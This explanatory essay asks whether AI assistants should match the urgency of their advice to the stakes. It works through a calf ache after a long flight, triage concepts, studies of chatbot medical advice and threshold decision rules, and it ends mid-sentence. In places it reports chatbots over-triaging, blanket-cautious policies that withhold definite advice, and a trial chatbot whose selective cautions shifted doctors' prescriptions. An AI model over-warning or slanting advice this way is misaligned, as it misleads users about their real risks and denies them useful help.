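# Should AI assistants scale the urgency of their advice to the actual stakes?

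## What it means to match urgency to stakes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many everyday questions about health, money, law and safety. They give the reader facts and also urge the reader, gently or strongly, to act on them. The companies that build assistants have to decide whether to train them to keep an even tone, to warn whenever harm is conceivable, or to match their urgency to what the reader stands to lose. Emergency nurses and public-warning agencies faced versions of this problem long before chatbots existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

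Suppose someone wakes up with an ache in one calf after an eleven-hour flight and asks an assistant whether it is a strain. The assistant could give a relaxed answer that lists a strain first, then cramp, then stiffness from hours in a narrow seat, and a blood clot in a deep vein last, with some advice about rest and stretching. Or it could give an urgent answer that starts with the clot, explains that an ache in one leg after a long flight is a reason to suspect it, and tells the person to have the leg examined today. The assistant would then add that it may well be a strain.

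A doctor checking these answers for errors would find none. People can mistake the first sign of a clot for a pulled muscle, according to Houston Methodist's patient page, *What You Need to Know About Deep Vein Thrombosis (DVT)*. In *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Pulmonary Embolism*, a chapter of the US government's handbook on travel medicine, Reyes and Abe (2026) describe the symptoms as nonspecific and say that diagnosis needs imaging. So no chat answer could have settled whether the ache was a clot. Yet one reader will probably rest the leg at home, while the other calls a clinic. An answer's decision effect is the difference it makes to what the user decides or does, compared with a different answer or none. These two accurate answers have different decision effects, and if the ache is a clot, the difference could be large.

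### What is at stake in a sore calf

Stakes are what a person could lose or gain from a decision, given how likely, severe and reversible each outcome is. They include what the person could lose by waiting, since waiting is nearly always an option.

Probability is the part people most easily get wrong. In *The Absolute Risk of Venous Thrombosis after Air Travel*, Kuipers, Cannegieter and colleagues (2007) followed 8,755 employees of international organisations for an average of 4.4 years. They counted 22 symptomatic clots within eight weeks of a flight of four hours or more, in 102,429 such flights, or one clot per 4,656 flights. That is the average risk for everyone who takes such a flight, but this user already has a symptom. Suppose, for illustration, that one long-haul passenger in a hundred comes home with a sore calf from any cause. About four in five of the clots in the study involved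 a leg, so if those all caused calf pain, roughly one sore calf in sixty would be due to a clot, nearly eighty times the per-flight figure. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the true risk could be much higher or lower, but the per-flight figure is clearly the wrong one to reassure this user with.

Asking a few questions about the user's medical history would change the estimate further. In some of the studies that Reyes and Abe review, 75 to 99% of people who developed a travel-related clot already had at least one other risk factor, such as recent surgery, an earlier clot or oestrogen use.

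Severity is easier to judge. Part of the clot can break off and travel to the lungs, which can be fatal, and even a clot that stays in place can cause long-term complications. As for reversibility, doctors can treat a clot with blood thinners, usually for three months or more, but nobody can undo a fatal embolism, whereas a wasted appointment takes up a day at most. Waiting a week makes little difference to a strain, but it gives a clot more time to reach the lungs.

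The stakes also include the harm done by unnecessary action, even if in this case that is mostly a lost afternoon and some worry. Kuipers and colleagues warned that people who overestimate the risk of flying may take potentially dangerous anti-clotting drugs that they do not need.

Developers already use part of this list. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, lists probability, severity and reversibility among the factors that affect how much weight a potential harm should get. There, the factors apply to harms that Claude's own responses might cause, so applying them to a user's calf is a small extension.

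### What makes an answer urgent

Here, the urgency of an answer means how strongly it pushes the user to act, and how soon. An answer conveys urgency through the step it recommends, the deadline it sets, the order of its points and its tone. Each of these can vary independently, even when the facts stay the same (for example, that a strain is plausible, a clot is possible, and clots are dangerous).

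Even good medical sources can recommend different steps for the same suspected condition. Britain's NHS, in its patient page *DVT (deep vein thrombosis)*, advises anyone who suspects a clot to ask for an urgent GP appointment or contact the 111 advice line. It reserves an ambulance or the emergency department for people who also have chest pain or feel short of breath. A vascular surgeon quoted by Houston Methodist tells people who suspect a clot to call their doctor and go to the emergency room. The two presumably agree about what a clot is and what it can do, so those facts alone don't determine the recommended step. The difference may come from how easily patients in each country can get a same-day appointment.

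A step without a deadline leaves a lot open. "See a doctor" is compatible with this afternoon and with some time next month. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), which sets out a scoring scheme for medical answers from language models, therefore counts advice as urgency advice only if it includes timing, such as "right away" or "can wait". A bare "see your doctor" scores as absent. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, a study that asked lay people to judge short case descriptions, ties the two together in its answer options:

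- let the problem get better on its own
- try to see a doctor within a week
- try to see a doctor within a day
- call 911 or go straight to the emergency department

There is decent evidence that such recommendations influence people. *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* reports a randomised trial in which 384 of 494 participants (77.7%) followed a decision aid's urgency advice. But it also cites a study in which only a minority of the people whom a symptom checker sent to the emergency department said they had gone. The paper suggests that users rely on such advice more when they are unsure whether they need professional care at all than when they are choosing between emergency and non-emergency care. The person with the sore calf is in the first situation, or close to it.

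The order of a list conveys urgency more subtly. The relaxed answer lists causes from most to least likely, while the urgent answer starts with the most dangerous. Both orders are honest, but every list has an order, so an assistant has to choose one.

People tend to confuse the tone of advice with the step it recommends and the deadline it sets. "Please get that leg looked at today, because a clot is one possibility and it's treatable" recommends the same step by the same deadline as a paragraph of capital letters about sudden death. Good nurses routinely set very short deadlines in a calm tone.

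### Seriousness and speed

A matter can be serious without being urgent. The *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's training material for nurses who assess patients on arrival, defines urgency as how quickly staff need to see a patient to prevent deterioration or further suffering, and severity as how far the body has departed from normal function. A patient who can safely wait, it notes, may still be severely ill. The Australasian scale these nurses use grades only urgency, in five categories with maximum waits from zero to 120 minutes.

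Public-warning agencies make the same separation in software. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a standard format for messages about hazards such as floods and fires, has one field for urgency (act immediately, within the hour, in the near future), another for severity (from minor to extreme) and a third for certainty (observed, likely, possible, unlikely). The recommended response, such as evacuating or monitoring the news, has its own field. According to the standard, urgency, severity and certainty "collectively distinguish less emphatic from more emphatic messages". A catastrophic flood that will probably hit a valley in three days would be coded as extreme, likely and in the near future. The scheme is coarse for personal advice because "possible" covers everything from just above zero to about 50%, so a one-in-sixty chance of a clot would get the same code as a one-in-three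 chance. Still, it shows that emphasis can be based on several judgements made separately.

Decisions about careers, treatments or large sums of money are often serious but not urgent. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* describes an exercise in which the author wrote out the advice an AI should give in important future scenarios, then compared it with responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One lesson was that the assistant should often say explicitly how important the decision is and ask whether the person should involve more people or gather more information. Stressing the importance of a choice can therefore lead the person to take longer over it. Other common decisions are urgent but minor, such as whether to buy a cheap train fare that ends at midnight. An assistant that treated urgency and seriousness as the same thing would handle both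 kinds of decision badly. It seems better to base the deadline on what the person would lose by waiting, and the seriousness of the language on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is.

### Errors in two directions

Triage means sorting cases by how soon they need attention. It can fail through under-triage, which means advising less care than a case needs, or advising it too late. *Emergent Triage Miss*, published on the US government's patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, gives the example of heart-attack patients whom triage staff had ranked as less urgent than they were. These patients waited longer for an electrocardiogram and for the treatment that restores blood flow to the heart.

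Over-triage is advising more or earlier care than the case needs. An assistant over-triages, for example, if it sends a user to an emergency department at midnight because both calves ached the morning after a hill run. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care notes that in a hospital, under-triage puts the patient at risk, while over-triage puts other patients in the waiting room at risk. An assistant that considers only its user will therefore account for most of the harm from under-triage but little of the harm from over-triage.

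A statement is calibrated when its strength matches the size of what it describes. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models put risks into words, collects several narrower definitions, including the match between a model's internal confidence and the confidence its wording expresses. If a patient's pain had a one in sixty chance of being caused by a clot, "a clot is unlikely but possible" would describe the risk accurately. "This could well be a clot" would overstate it, and "it's just a strain" would imply there was no risk.

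An answer can estimate the odds correctly and still give the wrong deadline, as in "A clot is unlikely, so see how it feels next week." Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that this happens because a recommendation combines an estimate of what is likely with a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters. Two clinicians who agree on the estimate may therefore recommend different things. The researchers add that no single weighting of these mistakes is correct for everyone. Staff at a crowded city hospital, staff at a remote clinic and a parent worrying at midnight can each reasonably want a different one.

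### Three rival policies

One policy is to use a neutral tone for everything. The assistant lists the possible causes in the same way whether the question is about the flight or the hill run, sets no deadline and leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, comes close to this for medical, legal and financial questions. Under those rules, the assistant should give information and a short disclaimer, but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional would be better placed to give. The best argument for neutrality is that users should make the decision, since they know their own tolerance for risk, their insurance and their distance from a hospital. A single system that nudges millions of people the same way also has a kind of influence that no family doctor ever had.

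An assistant that applied maximum caution to everything would answer any question touching on possible harm with the worst plausible explanation first and recommend the earliest care. The argument for this is that a missed emergency can be fatal, while an unnecessary visit usually takes up an evening, and the assistant cannot examine the person. The scoring scheme in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* reflects this asymmetry by penalising responses more heavily for playing down potentially serious symptoms than for escalating harmless ones. But in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots that under-triaged fewer emergencies leaned further towards over-triage, which the authors think may erode users' trust.

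Under the remaining policy, urgency scaled to the stakes, the flyer is told to act today, and the hill runner is told that sore calves are normal and what would change that. The main advantage is that users can learn from the tone of a warning which aches to act on, which they can't do if every ache gets the same alarm or the same calm. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), users of a tool that flags risks in chatbot conversations found its warnings most helpful when they named a specific problem, reflected the conversation and matched the consequences of a possible error. Those warnings were largely about the chatbot's own failings, such as invented facts, so the finding applies only indirectly to medical advice. Scaling urgency to the stakes is also the hardest policy for the assistant to follow, because it has to judge the stakes correctly from a few typed lines.

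The companies' own rulebooks mix these policies. Anthropic considers excessive warnings a possible fault in Claude and "false urgency" a form of manipulation, but it requires Claude to point users to emergency services whenever a life is at risk. OpenAI is reticent about medical advice, but one of its worked examples clearly scales urgency to the stakes. When a user on a live video call leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks out of view, the assistant should stay silent because a warning would be premature. If black smoke later rises from the pan, the assistant should speak up.

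## Accuracy or effect on decisions as the measure of good advice

People usually ask for advice because they have a choice to make. The airline passenger with the sore calf wants to know whether to spend the afternoon in a clinic, and facts about veins are useful mainly for deciding that. If advice exists to improve decisions, the obvious way to judge it is by whether it leads people to choose better.

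Accuracy still matters on this view, because false advice leads to a good decision only by luck, and a user who notices the error has less reason to listen next time. But accuracy can't rank two true answers that lead people to different decisions, as the two answers about the calf do. A defender of accuracy could count an answer as accurate only if it also recommends the right step by the right deadline. That definition would separate the two answers about the calf, but it would still count an answer as accurate when the reader misses, misunderstands or ignores its correct recommendation. How much this limitation matters depends on how often that happens.

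### What people do with correct advice

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice improves such choices, with 600 laypeople in Germany. Each participant read one of 27 symptom descriptions that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. The participant chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care at home, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checker app, and chose again. The table gives the percentage who chose the right level of care.

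| Type of case | Ada, before | Ada, after | ChatGPT, before | ChatGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| Emergency | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
| Doctor's appointment | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Self-care | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |

Ada's gain came mostly from cases that people could safely treat at home, which few participants had recognised at first. ChatGPT's total was flat, but the percentages imply that after reading its advice, ten fewer people recognised a self-care case, while five more recognised an emergency and three more a case for an ordinary appointment. These changes roughly cancel out only if every mistake counts the same. Someone who thought a missed emergency was ten times worse than a wasted appointment would say that ChatGPT had improved these decisions. The evidence for that is weak, because the percentages imply that only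 22 people in each group judged an emergency, and neither group's improvement on emergencies was statistically significant.

Most people kept their first choice. Of those who saw Ada's result, 16% moved to a less urgent option and 11% to a more urgent one. With ChatGPT, 4% chose a less urgent option and 13% a more urgent one. Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used the tools themselves, and some chose faster care when the information was confusing or overwhelming. One had been fairly sure the symptoms weren't urgent, but then felt confused because ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first.

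The trial has limits. Participants judged someone else's symptoms, and they saw a prepared results screen instead of typing their own questions. The researchers picked Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, and the version of ChatGPT dates from early 2024. The main comparison also doesn't show whether ChatGPT's advice was worse than Ada's or whether people made worse use of it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, separated those two explanations by testing the models with and without users. They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked which service they needed and which conditions had led them to that choice. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would usually use at home, mostly search engines and trusted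 websites. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group on either measure.

In the conversation logs, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations. This was well below their score on the full scenarios, partly because users often left out symptoms. Even when a model did mention a relevant condition, many users did not include it in their final answer. This was partly understandable, because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and only a third of these suggestions were correct. Counting the advice as good whenever the right condition appeared somewhere in the conversation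 would therefore have been far too generous.

Advice about what to do can get lost in the same way. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical triage by chatbots, includes a vague question about dizziness and a reply that combines self-care advice, a list of reasons to seek urgent care and a request for more information. A doctor might well approve each part, but the reader still has to work out which one to act on.

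The three models in the UK trial are from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge and probably ask better questions. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results with real users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google trial with 802 participants in the United States. It concluded that chatbots can safely help people prepare for a doctor's appointment, and that they help more when they follow a structured sequence of steps. This suggests that at least part of the gap is a design problem, which developers can work on.

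### Following advice and gaining from it

In the studies so far, people often failed to use good advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that people readily followed advice but got no measurable benefit from it. In the study, 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, which suggests that much of the 75.6% reflects a general readiness to try whatever a chatbot recommends, or at least to report having tried it.

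Luettgau and colleagues also examined whether people were choosier about following advice when more was at stake. A language model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a single score. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. The estimated rate fell slightly as the stakes rose, but the data were also compatible with no change. Among people who described their own problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. These findings are only correlational, because the researchers could not ethically assign people to serious or trivial problems. Still, if users don't become more careful on their own when the stakes rise, an assistant that always uses the same tone can't rely on them to make up for the caution its tone lacks.

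People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Bad advice is an unlikely explanation, because an automated check followed by manual review judged only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful, and a filter had already blocked those.

The result doesn't show that the advice was useless. Well-being after three weeks is a crude measure of a decision, since leaving a bad job can easily make the first month harder. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial didn't test whether either conversation was better than none. Participants also self-reported whether they followed the advice. But the result does show that the follow rate is not a measure of quality, because an assistant can be safe and persuasive without leaving people noticeably better off.

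### A signal to look or an instruction to move

Telling people exactly what to do may not always be the best way to improve their decisions. Chess is a convenient place to test this because engines can identify the best move and score every move that follows. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it flagged the same moments as important without suggesting a move (an attention signal). In the rest, players had no help.

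Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Action signals produced the better move at the critical moment, but once players were on their own again, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide, which the researchers call the "uncharted waters" effect. Attention signals improved the critical move less, but they also improved the moves after it. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of an action signal from the attention signal alone, while weaker players benefited less and often needed to be told more.

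*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, by Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, gives a reason why a correct instruction might backfire. The value of a move is its immediate gain plus the value of the position it leads to, which depends on who has to play that position. In an invented example, a chess engine would win 90% of games after a sharp move and 80% after a quiet one, while a club player would win 40% after the sharp move and 60% after the quiet one. The sharp move is objectively best, but a coach who recommended it to the club player would be giving accurate but bad advice.

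A flyer with a sore calf and a possible clot doesn't have thirty more moves to play, as a chess player might, and is almost always a novice at medicine. Both facts favour an explicit instruction, and Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection. The flyer probably needs to be told to have the leg examined today, with some idea of where to go. A bare warning that leg pain after a flight deserves attention would be a poor substitute. The case for an attention signal is stronger when the user is the expert, as in deciding whether to move in with a partner. Saying "this is hard to undo, so take your time over it" may then do more good than giving a verdict.

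### Trials that track real care

Most studies of health chatbots measure only what people say they will do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice largely measured intentions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, compared two generations of triage tools and also measured intent.

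People's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they do. Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, followed people who used Ada through the app of Portugal's largest private healthcare network. They checked users' hospital records for the next 14 days and emailed those who had no recorded visit. Of 659 people with a stated plan and a known outcome, only 45% followed the plan they had stated after reading Ada's report.

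In the same study, among people whose care a panel of doctors could rate, 30% had an appropriate plan before using Ada and 35% had one straight afterwards, but 64% ended up getting appropriate care. After they stated their plan, the app showed them buttons for booking a suitable appointment, which may have contributed to the later improvement. But there was no control group, and people's symptoms also got better or worse in the meantime, so nobody can say how much of the change would have happened anyway.

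Cotte and colleagues also report that the correctness of Ada's urgency advice did not significantly predict who got appropriate care in their statistical model. This is weaker evidence against accuracy as a measure of good advice than it may seem, because the model also adjusted for whether people had an appropriate plan after reading the report. Good advice would work mainly by improving that plan, so the adjustment could hide most of its effect.

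A trial at a hospital in Sichuan, China, provided a much stronger test. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments and compared 11,666 completed visits. Patients with access used it before only 17% of their visits. Even so, the offer cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. The estimated effects for patients who used the chatbot were about five times larger. Because all the patients had already booked appointments, the trial can't show whether a chatbot changes who goes to a doctor.

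In the trial's conversation logs, the chatbot attached a caution to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended tests without reservation in 94.5% of the cases where it discussed them. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients brought up testing in 8.5% of their messages, and the chatbot did so in 58.2% of its replies. Antibiotics do have side effects and tests are often useful, so someone checking each sentence for accuracy might have found little to correct. But the chatbot's warnings were selective, and this slant showed up in what doctors prescribed.

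Randomised trials have also measured real decisions elsewhere. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots*, a systematic review, describes one in which families offered a chatbot about the HPV vaccine were nearly four times as likely to get or schedule a vaccination as families with usual care. Another chatbot, meant to interest adolescents in HIV-prevention drugs, led to fewer appointments than outreach through their peers. These results depend heavily on the comparison, since a chatbot that is less effective than peer outreach might still be more effective than a leaflet.

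### Objections to judging by decisions

An assistant rarely finds out what happened after it gave advice. If a user asks whether they have a blood clot in their leg, the conversation will probably end before the assistant can learn the answer. It therefore seems odd to judge its advice by a standard it usually can't check.

A standard for judging advice can be useful even if the adviser can't observe whether each answer meets it. Doctors prescribe drugs based on trials in other people, and a developer can likewise test a way of answering on a sample of consenting users and apply what it learns to the rest. The Sichuan and Portuguese studies show that researchers can link conversations to medical records, but those records mostly cover people who sought care. Cotte and colleagues never learned what 749 of their 1,470 participants did, and they couldn't rate the 50 who reported managing at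 home, because there were no clinical notes to review. People who don't seek care are the ones an overly relaxed answer would put at risk, so a developer relying on records alone would tend to miss under-triage.

Others object that an adviser owes users the truth, and that the decision is then up to them. The German trial gives this some support. Kopka and colleagues describe users as supervisors who combine the advice with their own knowledge before deciding, which made them fairly resistant to errors. Of 29 people who had chosen correctly and then saw wrong advice from Ada, 21 kept their answer.

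An assistant can't avoid influencing people. Developers adopted cautious rules about medication partly to keep assistants from acting as doctors, and Chen and colleagues attribute the shift in prescriptions and tests to that caution. Since every answer has some effect, a developer who declines to measure it is choosing not to know what it is. A better way to respect the user's authority is to consider their preferences when defining an improvement. If a user understands the risk and would rather wait, an answer that helps them wait sensibly has succeeded. Respect for that authority also limits how an assistant may influence users, because a standard that rewarded any change in behaviour would reward manipulation.

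A harder objection to answer is that people often disagree about which decision is better. Chen and colleagues declined to say whether their chatbot had done good overall. Fewer antibiotics might mean less overtreatment, or it might mean that some patients went without drugs they needed. Cotte and colleagues warn that rating schemes tend to assume one correct option when several may be reasonable, and that an emergency visit that looks unnecessary on a Tuesday may be sensible on a Sunday, when no other clinic is open. Doctors and patients can also disagree about the quality of the help. In the Google trial, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings and participants' ratings.

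Still, the three doctors who independently rated the Portuguese visits all gave the same answer in 344 of 385 cases. Bean and colleagues used only scenarios on which three doctors agreed unanimously, which made the scoring fair, but their trial did not test contested cases. A sensible developer would likewise score choices against expert consensus where it exists. Where there is none, the developer would have to check whether the choice fits the user's own priorities, which is much harder. The objection still mostly holds for careers and relationships, and nobody has yet shown how to score those decisions well.

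Finally, the way a decision turns out doesn't always show whether it was a good one. On the rough odds worked out earlier, about one in sixty sore calves after a long flight is due to a clot. If an evaluator scored each answer by its outcome, advice to rest at home would look right fifty-nine times in sixty. Urgent advice to go to a clinic would look like a false alarm just as often, even if a one-in-sixty chance of a clot is well worth an afternoon there.

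Judging a decision by what the person and the assistant could have known when it was made avoids this problem. The Portuguese panel worked this way, rating each visit without seeing later test results, treatments or return visits. Outcomes become informative over many cases. Among sixty flyers there would be about one clot, so luck would largely determine which wording looked better, but among six thousand there would be about a hundred.

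### Outcomes, choices and understanding

"Effect on decisions" can refer to what happened to people, what they chose, or what they understood when they chose it. Luettgau and colleagues measured an outcome, well-being, while Kopka and colleagues measured choices. Bean and colleagues also measured choices, and they measured understanding more roughly by asking people to name the medical conditions behind their choice.

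In that last trial the two measures gave different results. People who used a language model chose the right service about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The model users seemed to have less idea of why they chose as they did. Naming a condition is a limited test of understanding, since a person can know that a leg needs urgent attention without knowing the word "thrombosis". But the difference could matter later. A flyer who goes to a clinic only because an assistant said so may not connect breathlessness the next morning with the leg.

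Understanding can't be the whole standard either, since someone can understand the risk and still put off the appointment until it is too late. For urgent questions about health or safety, the person's choice seems the best main measure, provided that the evaluator judges it on what was knowable at the time and uses outcomes from large samples as a check. For serious personal decisions, understanding should probably count for more. A panel of doctors can judge whether the flyer should have gone to a clinic that day, but there is no comparable expert judgment on whether a teacher should take a job abroad. A researcher can still find out whether she knew, when she signed the contract, that her old school would not hold her post.

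## Choosing the level of urgency from odds and costs

A doctor judging whether the flyer should have gone to a clinic that day has to weigh the mistake of going with only a strain against the mistake of staying home with a clot. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gave medicine a simple rule for this comparison, and weather forecasters use much the same rule to decide when to issue a warning. An assistant could use it too, although people disagree about some of the inputs.

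### The action threshold

The probability that the user has a clot is p. C is the burden of going to the clinic without a clot, which covers a lost afternoon, the fare and some worry. L is how much worse off a user with a clot ends up, on average, by staying at home instead of going in.

If the assistant urges the user to go, the advice is a mistake only when there is no clot, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C. If the assistant advises waiting, the average cost is p × L. Urging action is therefore cheaper when

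p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is better, on average, than waiting. If a missed clot is 50 times as bad as a wasted afternoon, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

This is why an unlikely diagnosis can justify urgent advice. Suppose a hundred users each have a 3% chance of a clot. If they all go to a clinic, 97 of them waste an afternoon. If they all stay at home, three of them have a missed clot, which is as bad as 150 wasted afternoons if each missed clot counts as 50. The assistant should send them, even though it expects nearly all of them to be fine. Doctors often reason this way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty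 before starting chemotherapy, because it is so toxic.

The rough estimate for the flyer was one in sixty, or 1.7%, slightly below 2%. At that probability, the two options break even when L is 59. Since a clot can be fatal, many people would put L well above that, which makes the urgent answer right. But the 1.7% estimate and the cost of 50 both rest on invented numbers, so the small gap between the estimate and 2% means little.

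L should include only the harm that prompt action would prevent. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

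The probability and the cost also have to be defined consistently. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that when the same event defines both the disease and the harm, as with a recurrent clot, the usual calculation counts that event twice. Multiplying the chance of any clot by the cost of a death would be a similar mistake. If p covers all clots, L has to be an average over all of them, including those that would have done little damage.

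Finally, the rule requires a realistic p. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline a biopsy. Similarly, an assistant that is good at telling which users are sicker can still give most of them the wrong advice if its probabilities are inaccurate.

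### What a question is worth

Suppose another user's calf aches after a three-hour train journey, and the chance of a clot is 1%. That is below the 2% threshold, so an assistant that had to answer at once should suggest rest. But it could first ask, for example, whether one calf is more swollen than the other. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90% of people with a clot would answer yes and 90% of people without one would answer no.

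Of a thousand such users, ten have a clot, and nine of those ten answer yes. Of the 990 without a clot, 99 also answer yes. A user who answers yes therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of a clot, or 8.3%. A user who answers no has a 1 in 892 chance, or about 0.1%. A single answer therefore puts the user's chance of a clot well above or well below the threshold.

If the assistant sends nobody to a clinic, it misses ten clots, each counted as 50 wasted afternoons, for an average loss of 0.50 afternoons per person. If it sends everybody, 990 people waste an afternoon, for an average loss of 0.99. If it sends only those who answer yes, it misses one clot and 99 people waste an afternoon, for an average loss of 0.149. Asking takes a few seconds of typing and saves 0.351 afternoons per person compared with sending nobody, the best policy that doesn't involve asking.

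*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a procedure for language models. For each question it might ask, the model predicts the possible answers, estimates how much they would improve its final choice, and subtracts a penalty for the user's time. It asks the question with the highest resulting value and stops when no question has a value above zero. In the paper's tests, a correct medical diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal guessing game. The procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It relies on the model's own probabilities, so a badly calibrated model could ask the wrong questions or stop too early.

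The assistant should advise some users without asking a question first. Pauker and Kassirer showed that a test is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two limits. For the swelling question, with L at 50, the limits are about 0.2% and 15%. Below 0.2%, even a yes would leave the user under the 2% threshold. Above 15%, even a no would leave them over it, so the assistant should skip the question and tell them to go.

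The useful questions are those whose answers could change the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) recommends asking first about age, any danger signs, and the symptom's location, severity, timing and course. Users can't be expected to know which details matter, so the assistant has to ask. But *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) warns that models may list a dangerous diagnosis without asking about the sign that would point to it.

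### Four levels instead of two

Real advice has more than two levels of urgency. An assistant might recommend self-care, a routine appointment, a same-day appointment or emergency care. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) solved the equivalent problem for Australia's Bureau of Meteorology in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. Under their rule, forecasters issue the highest warning for which the chance of conditions at least that severe exceeds a fixed threshold. In their rainfall example, a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so forecasters should warn of very heavy rain when its probability is above 25%.

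Suppose a user has an 80% chance of needing only self-care, a 16% chance of needing a routine appointment, a 3% chance of needing same-day care and a 1% chance of needing an emergency department. If the threshold is 2%, the chance of needing emergency care is too low to recommend it. But the chance of needing same-day care or something faster is 4%, so the assistant should recommend a same-day appointment, even though self-care is by far the most likely need.

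Taggart and colleagues advise against giving each level of public warning its own threshold. An ambulance costs much more than a phone call, which is a reason to use separate thresholds for medical advice. But with a threshold of 0.5% for emergency care and 5% for same-day care, the user above would qualify for the emergency department and not for a same-day appointment. The scheme Taggart and colleagues propose keeps one threshold and gives more weight to errors at the higher levels. In the rainfall example, missing very heavy rain altogether is penalized five times as heavily as missing ordinary heavy rain.

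Evaluators who ignore how far off an answer was can reward bad advice. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a triage test for Nigerian primary care, includes a "lenient" score that counts any answer except local treatment as safe for a patient who needs immediate referral. A model could get full marks on that score by giving every such patient the middle level of urgency.

Telephone nurses rarely estimate probabilities for each level of urgency. They work down a list of warning signs, starting with the most urgent, and the first one present decides the advice. One question in their guidelines is whether vomit contains red or black blood, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had a language model follow 314 such guidelines. On 566 test cases, its over-triage rate was 2%, against 44% when the same model chose a level directly.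 The test favoured the guidelines, because its writers built each case around a question from them. The system also treated any sign missing from a nurse's notes as absent, which would be risky in a chat, where the user may not have mentioned it.

An assistant can also name a sign for the user to watch for later. The train passenger who answered no still has a 1 in 892 chance of a clot. To raise that above the 2% threshold, a new sign would have to be about eighteen times as common in people with a clot as in people without one. Sudden breathlessness might qualify, but "if it gets worse" almost certainly doesn't, because many strains get worse for a day or two. Breathlessness may also mean that a clot has reached the lungs, which raises L and justifies a faster response. A useful answer would therefore advise calling an ambulance for sudden breathlessness and arranging a same-day visit for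 new swelling.

### Comparing policies when people disagree about L

Medical researchers often compare policies by their net benefit, which Vickers and colleagues describe as a kind of profit. The income is the number of sick people the policy catches, and the expenditure is the number of well people it sends needlessly, converted at an exchange rate that depends on the threshold:

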